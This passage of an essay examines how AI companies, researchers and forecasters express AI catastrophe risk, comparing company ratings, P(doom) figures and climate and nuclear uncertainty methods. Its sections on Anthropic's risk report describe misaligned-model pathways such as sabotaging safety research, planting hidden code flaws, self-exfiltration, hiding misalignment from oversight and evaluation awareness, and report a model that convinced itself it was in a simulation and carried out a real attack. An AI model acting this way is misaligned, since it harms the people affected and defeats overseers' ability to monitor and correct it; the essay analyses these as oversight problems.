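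In its standard form, the network can't represent a loop, such as attackers changing tactics when defenders improve. It also needs a probability for every combination of causes. An event with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 probabilities, and one with ten requires 1,024, most of which no expert has ever thought about. The authors include developers of both methods, so it is not surprising that they call the two complementary. But they are candid about the weaknesses of each and don't claim that either is ready for regulators.

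Their most important warning for regulators is that a model of nine scenarios leaves out every other way AI could cause damage. Workshop participants therefore thought many current methods might give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is adequate for comparing defences but not for declaring a model safe, because the total risk could be above a threshold even when the modelled part is below it. A company could calculate a low figure honestly, report it under the EU code, and still have shown very little about whether its model is safe.

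Participants also questioned whether more detail helps. Where data are poor, a complicated model can seem more accurate than it is, even though small changes in doubtful inputs greatly change its results. They preferred several different models of the same risk. If two models disagree about the yearly damage but both rank the same defence first, a government can still use the ranking. Nuclear regulators could similarly have used the reactor study's list of dangerous accidents without trusting its overall estimate.

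Nobody at the workshop solved the problem of validating AI risk models, since the models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. The participants suggested testing parts of a risk model, for example by running an experiment on how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. They also worried about circularity when an AI model estimates the danger of AI. A more capable model might recognise that it was in a risk assessment and answer differently as a result.

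Some participants also thought AI companies should produce the first version of a risk model and outside evaluators should then challenge it using independent information. They agreed less about who the evaluators should be, but the paper firmly opposes letting one organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it. This separation will be hard to arrange while so few people know the subject. A RAND researcher co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, and in 2026 SaferAI published lessons from an external review of a Google DeepMind safety argument.

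The workshop also considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models built by separate research groups. Participants liked the idea but noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had pressured the panel. They expected AI companies and their home countries to have similar reasons to press for low figures.

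## AI companies: official ratings in words, staff estimates in percentages

European rules let AI companies express their risk estimates in words, and the companies usually do so in their official judgements. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a cybersecurity rating of "Critical". In November Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "low". Some people at these companies also give percentages in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI going very badly at 25% in September 2025. A year later Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

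AI companies' official ratings come with long documents but no probabilities, and their staff give percentages with almost no explanation. A minister who saw only the ratings would probably worry much less than one who saw only the percentages.

### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy that describes dangerous abilities in advance and sets out what the company will do once a model has them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained what this meant for Astra: given suitable tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out attacks that use them, without a person directing each stage. A test score alone can't settle this, because someone has to decide how many systems count as "many"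 and which ones are well protected.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, from recent tests and expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in Astra. When it released the model on 3 September, it stated that Astra met the threshold. This was a stronger claim, because a company that sees a 20% chance of a dangerous ability can't rule it out but has no grounds for announcing that the model has it.

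OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, but it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first. On 22 September, after the launch, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

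"Critical" describes what Astra can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes how much harm Anthropic expects from a model's misbehaviour after accounting for the company's safeguards, so one model could deserve both ratings.

Company insiders make the final decision in both cases. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders accept or reject it. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, left the decision to the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

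### What goes into "low"

Anthropic's rating concerns misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company did a trial run in October 2025 with a report on the models it had deployed by that summer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and the rating has since risen. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was one of the main authors, and Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers.

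| Date and subject | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026, risk report | "Very low" |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 | "Very low" |
| August 2026, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |
| November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 | "Low" |

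Anthropic attaches no probability to its risk ratings of "low" and "very low". In the summary of Mythos 5's system card, Anthropic (2026) first printed "low" by mistake, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later it raised the rating to "low", and journalists led with the change, as in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Much of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the August rating. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as doing deliberately poor work on safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, copying itself out of the company's computers or distorting decisions in a major government. Anthropic then considers several kinds of misalignment. It has already seen some misalignment in its models, which it thinks is too mild to cause a catastrophe.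 Misalignment that nobody has noticed might affect everything a model does, or might appear only in certain situations. For each kind, the company judges how likely and how harmful it would be, and whether staff and monitoring systems would stop it in time. Finally, it argues that the eight pathways are enough to consider and that nobody is likely to have trained a model to be misaligned on purpose.

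Anthropic's assessment has the same structure as Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk, with words in place of his probabilities. Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely", and says it is "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" means a 50% to 80% chance of success, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe by this route is between 0.2% and 5%. The upper figure is 25 times the lower one, and a reader can't tell which is closer to what Anthropic had in mind.

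The most important claim in Anthropic's report is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round its oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims infer that a kind of misalignment is rare because Anthropic has not seen it. If the models could hide misalignment, all of those claims would fail together. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the report's limitations.

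### What the ratings leave unquantified

Mythos 5.2 often behaves as if it knows it is being tested, which makes the claim about covert abilities harder to check. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits scored at least 6 out of 10 for this awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic defines such a score as a sign that the awareness influenced something the model chose to do. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

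The size of the effect could change the rating. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the audits find nothing. If the audits would catch such a fault 90% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 1%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time because the model recognises tests, her estimate should fall only to about 7%.

The direction matters because a model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. In 2026 one of Anthropic's models caused a real security incident during an evaluation. According to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The letter says the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began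 reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model gives the greater uncertainty after these incidents as the reason for the move from "very low" to "low".

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents, calls the judgements on risk categories "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers data, the numbers rise with each model, and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this usually produces good decisions, and he tentatively accepts the "low" rating. His complaint is clearest on biology, where graders in one exercise estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for the previous model. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for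 feasibility. He agrees that the model is below the threshold, but wants to know what result would have put it above.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is closer to a number, since it refers to progress at twice the pace before AI assistance. METR's November estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, but the range around it extends well above and below 2, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

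A rating also depends on whether the safeguards are running. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The February judgement on this risk had assumed better protection than was in place, and Anthropic later downgraded the judgement.

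### "More than 10%" becomes a headline

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger wrote on X the same day, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

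In his post, he speaks for an unspecified "we" when he claims that extinction is possible, but only for himself when he gives a probability. "It" most naturally refers to the chance that AI will kill everyone, but he doesn't state this outright.

The next day CBS News joined the two sentences in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Taken literally, the headline is a weaker claim than Hubinger's. For example, if there were a 10% chance that AI became able to kill everyone, and a 20% chance that it would then do so, the risk of extinction would be 2%. Most readers probably understood what he meant, but only by ignoring the word "could".

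Other outlets changed other parts of the message. Scribner (2026) wrote of a "non-zero chance" in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer published that day, but that phrase would also describe odds of one in a billion. On 10 September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The headline refers to extinction, but people could lose control of AI without dying out.

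Shendruk quotes Hubinger exactly but writes a few lines later that his figure was for 2030. A decade from his post ends in 2036. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. She made this slip in an article about taking such numbers too seriously, so hostile readers can distort a number as easily as credulous ones. By 12 October, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) said Coxon had resigned days before Hubinger's post.

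Amodei's figure lost details too. Scribner gives it as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", without a deadline. Scribner also points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's 25% may therefore reflect a lower or higher estimate of extinction than Hubinger's 10%.

The "low" rating and Hubinger's figure are also compatible. Anthropic rated its own present models, while Hubinger estimated the risk from every company's models over a decade, including models not yet built. Suppose each new model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which many people would call low, and companies worldwide release 50 of them in ten years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%. A regulator who approves models one at a time could therefore make decisions that each seem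 reasonable but together create an unacceptable risk.

### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

An official rating can delay a product, so a company has an interest in keeping it low. OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against this. It announced the Critical rating itself and released the model less than four weeks after its first warning. But the policy allowed the release, so the rating harmed the company less than its name suggests. It may even have impressed customers who wanted help with cyberdefence.

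The companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and brought three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The August report lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising thresholds may be sensible, because the companies wrote them before seeing the models they apply to. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies, so outsiders can check each change.

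Candour can also expose a company to criticism. The congressional letter quotes Anthropic's own account of the incidents and calls what the company disclosed "troubling on its own terms". A company that had investigated less would have given the lawmakers less to quote. Legal departments therefore have a reason to prefer words such as "low", which nobody can prove wrong after an accident. Still, Anthropic raised its rating and revealed that Model 2 existed, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it with disclosing more than it had to.

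High percentages can also serve a company's interests. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) lists making safety a universal practice "backstopped by law" among its goals, and a worried public makes such laws more likely. These laws might also burden competitors that spend less on safety. Being known for its fear of AI could help the company recruit researchers who share that fear, although this is a guess.

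The most common suspicion is that warnings about AI are financially motivated. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the warnings returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. The economics writer Duncan Weldon also mentions cynics who can see why companies would talk up their technology's power at such a time. Public alarm doesn't seem to reduce sales much. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

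This evidence fits the theory but doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Benthall acknowledges that such fears are much older than the share sales and helped to motivate several of the companies' founders. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up stock options in a company rumoured to be about to go public. That is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. Hubinger kept his job, so his post is weaker evidence of sincerity, but an employee trying to raise the share price would have had safer options than predicting that the product might kill its buyers.

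### Criticisms of the number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

An inductive estimate uses past cases. An insurer can predict a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and will get an answer within perhaps 20% whichever reasonable set of records it picks. Philip Tetlock has argued that even unusual political events resemble past ones. Greece leaving the euro, for example, would have counted as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control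 of it.

A deductive estimate uses a trusted model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to the rare large ones and calculate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Attempts to do the same for AI, such as Cotra's, assume that AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those about asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

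That leaves subjective estimates, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't explain a guess might ask us to trust her record instead, but an excellent record on elections wouldn't convince anybody that aliens would land within a year.

A careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that her model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken, in which case the risk would be 10%. Her overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from her two guesses. No calculation can provide those guesses, since a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong.

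These arguments show that Hubinger's figure could be wrong by a large factor, but not that it is too high. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Narayanan and Kapoor also accept Scott Alexander's argument that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events.

Hubinger's guess could be informative because he has reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence on misalignment. But that evidence concerns existing models, whose risk Anthropic rates as low. His 10% must therefore come mostly from his expectations about future models, where inside access helps less.

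Benthall objects that the event itself is unclear. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and he finds "AI" too vague to be a hazard in this sense. He attributes the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" to another researcher, Samuel Marks, and mocks it because it is hard to think of an outcome similar to extinction. A forecaster could fix this by defining the event, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when it asks about the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, but the lack of past cases would remain.

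### Criticisms of its use

Narayanan and Kapoor's deepest objection would apply even if a forecaster were right. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them, and it can't do that by citing a number that the forecaster can't explain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept companies and other private bodies using such forecasts, because their objection concerns state power.

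They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. Officials who take the numbers literally pose the opposite danger. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern, and a government could justify nearly any measure.

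Officials who don't state a probability still have to judge how likely a disaster is. Suppose a licensing scheme would cost $10 billion a year and would cut by a tenth the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The scheme is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above 1%. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if she never names a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that whoever wants a restriction bears the burden of proof doesn't change this, because it doesn't show how large the risk is.

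They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and add that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also do well if the risk is high. The objection undermines their confidence about restrictions, but it doesn't answer their doubts about the percentages.

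Another reader noticed that P(doom) does not measure how much a policy would change the risk, which a government needs to know to choose between policies. For asteroids, a government can compare the risk if nobody acts with the risk if someone deflects the asteroid. For AI, nobody can define what doing nothing would mean, because all the danger comes from human activity and developers make their models more controllable as part of making them useful. It is unclear from Hubinger's 10% estimate whether he assumes that companies and governments will carry on as they are.

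The economist Tim Harford reaches a similar conclusion in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He lists small talk, attention and reputation as uses of forecasts before he gets to better decisions. He gives the example of a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the planners had not thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a minister with a perfect estimate of P(doom) would still not know whether to worry about escaped models, homemade viruses or a war. Harford sees more promise in the AIRO dashboard, which also covers smaller disasters that people can observe and learn from.

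Harford's criticism does not apply to every use of a percentage. Hubinger's post got more attention than most safety reports, and a single figure may persuade a legislator to hold a hearing, though it is much less help in deciding what the law should require.

Economists have mostly asked about other dangers. The Clark Center, which polls academic economists, took up AI risk that month. Weldon's article for the Clark Center Forum, *AI Risks* (2026), mentions P(doom) and then turns to the danger that investors have overpaid for AI companies. Weldon asks economists how worrying the investment boom is, which, unlike extinction, can be compared with past cases. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Investment in earlier technologies of similar importance peaked at 2–5%, and Weldon points to the inflated share prices that accompanied railways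 and the internet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists named existential risk from AI among the unlikely outcomes that could upset their forecasts of economic growth, particularly if AI advances rapidly.

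## Safeguards for honest uncertainty

Readers of Anthropic's "low" rating had to guess what probability the company meant. Hubinger gave a probability, but no range and almost no reasoning. Climate scientists and nuclear regulators have tried ways of stating uncertainty that fall between a one-word rating and a single number, and researchers have tested how well some of them work.

### Numbers beside the words

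The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed scale of phrases.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

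Like Sherman Kent's table of odds, the scale ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. The scale also offers some protection against pressure from clients. Government delegates review the panel's summaries line by line before publication, and a delegate who wants a milder phrase has to argue for a different range.

It helps readers much less. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues paid 223 volunteers $10 each to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table at any time. Two further groups saw a range of numbers beside each phrase. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, reported these median estimates:

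| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Without numbers in the sentence | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

People interpreted every phrase as closer to the middle of the probability scale than intended. Without numbers, half of them thought "very unlikely" meant a chance of at least one in three. Being able to open the table helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. Double negatives probably caused some of the confusion, since they appeared in three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

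Budescu's group later repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. Numbers in brackets again brought readers closer to the intended meaning. In a study of 924 people, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the phrases that American intelligence agencies have used since 2015. Readers agreed with the official meaning 66% of the time when the sentence included the numbers and 32% of the time when they saw no numbers. A link to the table or a pop-up note made little difference.

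Anthropic could remove much of the ambiguity in its reports by printing a probability range beside "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". This would add only a few characters to a sentence. The main drawback is for the writer, whom readers could then prove wrong.

The IPCC's scale has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Its categories overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely", and an author under pressure can choose the weaker phrase without breaking the rules. Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC separate the categories and move their boundaries closer to how the public reads the words. The scale also has no finer categories below 1%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI and a risk of one in a million would both be "exceptionally unlikely".

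Besides its likelihood scale, the IPCC has a confidence scale based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. Authors can state their confidence in a finding without giving a likelihood, which eases some of the pressure to give numbers. RAND did something similar when it called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

### Publishing the whole spread

In 1978 the Lewis review found that the reactor safety study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC responded most fully in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, which covered five nuclear plants and gave probability distributions where the earlier study had mostly given single figures. Distributions are a defence against pressure to quantify, because clients still get numbers but can see how much the analysts do not know.

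Where data were lacking, the NRC used expert elicitation. It set up seven panels of three to ten people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists trained the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers, because people tend to be overconfident. The panels heard presentations on each issue and then had one to four months to do their own analysis.

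When the panels met again, the experts discussed their methods but not their figures, because people often shift towards the rest of a group. Interviewers then questioned them in private. The analysts gave every expert equal weight, a simple rule that had done best in many studies, and sent each distribution back to its author to check. They then combined the distributions by repeated random draws, as SaferAI's team later did for ransomware.

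One of the five plants was Surry in Virginia, which the 1975 study had also analysed. The results below, from the NRC's *NUREG-1150*, are in core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years.

| Cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore estimate | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Earthquakes, industry estimate | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |

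The 1975 study had given a single figure of 46 for failures inside the plant. An official could have said that the risk had halved by comparing 46 with the new median, or that it had hardly changed by comparing 46 with the new mean. Because the NRC published the whole row, anyone could see that the range was much wider than the gap between 46 and either figure.

The choice between median and mean can reverse a ranking of dangers, which matters to an engineer deciding what to strengthen first. Failures inside the plant were a bigger danger than earthquakes when compared by medians, but earthquakes were three times as dangerous when compared by means, using the Livermore estimate.

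The two earthquake estimates came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, under contract to the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which worked for the utilities. EPRI's mean was about a fifth of Livermore's, which suited the industry. The difference also had technical causes. Livermore's analysts allowed for much more uncertainty about how ground shaking fades with distance, while EPRI's divided the region into finer earthquake zones. The NRC thought both methods were fundamentally sound. It ran both estimates through the same model of the plant and printed both results, so readers could see how much the results depended on the choice of earthquake experts.

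A committee led by Herbert Kouts, which included Norman Rasmussen, reviewed the study. Taylor (1990) passed its findings to the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*. The committee endorsed showing full distributions and said the right summary figure depends on the question. For safety decisions it leaned towards the mean or a higher figure, which gives more weight to pessimistic experts. It also expected officials to keep using single values. It wrote that if these met the safety goals, the tendency was "to accept the situation and move on to the next question".

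The committee noticed that an average, like a median, can hide a split panel. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, about 90% of the calculated deaths depended on whether molten fuel would burn through a steel shell around the reactor. Some experts thought it almost always would, and most of the others thought it almost never would. If half the panel says 95% and half says 5%, the average is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes.

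The method was also laborious, since many experts each had to produce several thousand numbers with written reasons. The NRC's first draft, in 1987, used a looser procedure that most reviewers criticised, so the agency had to repeat the elicitation. The committee doubted that anyone would attempt something on this scale again for several years. The NRC still uses expert elicitation, though, and *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) sets out its current procedure. AI risk modellers have worked on a much smaller scale. SaferAI, for example, used a single panel of nine.

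### What would change their minds by 2030

A full distribution shows what experts believe, but not whether they are right. For distant risks, one way to check is to score forecasters on related questions that resolve soon. A forecaster who shades her answers to suit a funder then gets a worse score. This method takes time, however. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to build a long enough record.

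The harder problem is finding near-term questions that matter enough. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for such questions. The institute called this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

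| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

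One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points between a typical pair.

An example with invented figures shows why one question does so little to bring estimates together. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20% and thinks such a report is 80% likely. She would move to 21% if it appeared and 16% if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks the report is 20% likely, and would move to 0.4% if it appeared and 0.05% if it did not. Both are consistent, since each person's possible future estimates, weighted by their probability, average out to the present one. The sceptic thinks the report is unlikely, and so expects the expert's estimate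 to fall to about 17% on average. The expert expects a report, but it would raise the sceptic's estimate by only a fraction of a percentage point. If the report appears, the gap between them widens slightly.

The project was more successful at locating the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. A minister who saw only the 20% and 0.12% estimates would not guess that the sceptics were so pessimistic about the long run.

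One reader of the results thought the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates counted heavily against the case for alarm. He argued that superforecasters had little to lose by raising theirs to 2%, whereas people who have built careers on AI safety want it to be important. The argument has some force, but the sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and superforecasters have since turned out to have underestimated AI progress. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on long theoretical arguments, so the concerned group's use of them need not mean that the group is too easily persuaded by them.

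Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, referred some of the concerned experts to the institute, and the effective altruism community referred others. That was reasonable for a study of disagreement, but the 20% is the view of people within the funder's network and should not be presented as the view of AI experts in general.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

In the same project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Reciprocal scoring, which the institute had used in its 2022 tournament, also uses other people's judgements as evidence. Under this method, two groups forecast the same question without communicating. Each member of the first group gives a probability q and receives a penalty of (q − m)², where m is the second group's median forecast. Members of the second group are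 scored the same way against the first group's median.

Because the rule needs no outcome, it can also score forecasts about policies that a government considers and rejects, which ordinary scoring cannot. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring or an ordinary scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try as hard as scoring against real outcomes does, at least when the truth can be found.

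Reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how closely they predict another group's forecast, cannot detect an error that both groups share. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 0.5%, but both groups have read the same reports and settle near 5%. A forecaster who correctly says 0.5% is penalised (0.005 − 0.05)², or about 0.002, while one who says 5% is penalised almost nothing. A CIA analyst in 1960 who knew that the Soviet Union would have only a handful of missiles the next year would have scored badly against the Air Force, which forecast 200.

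Choosing groups with different backgrounds reduces shared error, but it also lets members guess the other group's answer from its known views. A sceptic who knows that the other group is worried about AI scores best by giving their usual figure, whatever she believes. An organiser can ask for her own estimate separately, but reciprocal scoring doesn't reward it. The method therefore works best between groups similar enough not to have known leanings but different enough not to make the same mistakes, and it is hard to be sure that two groups meet both conditions.

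### Money from the company under test

Groups can also share an error because the same funder chose them or pays them. The mildest remedy is to disclose the funder's role. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Only then did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

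Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, which it had verbally agreed not to train on, although Epoch had kept some back for testing. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder to be able to tell the contributors.

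The episode damaged trust in a benchmark that may have been sound. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's higher figure was false. But Epoch published a result unfavorable to its funder, which is some evidence of independence. Readers could recognize this only because they now knew that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

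Disclosing a financial interest is easy, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers disclosed their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate.

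Having several funders reduces the damage any one of them can do by leaving, though RAND found that each new sponsor was also another it might offend. Having several does little if they all favor the same conclusions.

A stricter rule is for evaluators to refuse payment from the party they assess. METR says that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations, although companies have given it free model access and compute credits. METR has disagreed with companies that gave it access. For example, it said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic thought they had not reached.

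Access can influence an evaluator as much as money can. A company can deny METR access next time or restrict what it publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, a condition METR disclosed. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic also left out some of the evidence behind its conclusions. Readers can take the approval condition into account, but they cannot know what an unrestricted report would have contained.

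The policy also makes METR depend on donors, many of whom support its work because they worry about AI. This is a smaller conflict of interest than taking fees from the company under test, since a donor gains nothing from a particular verdict on a model. It could still affect which dangers METR looks for.

### Auditors by 31 December

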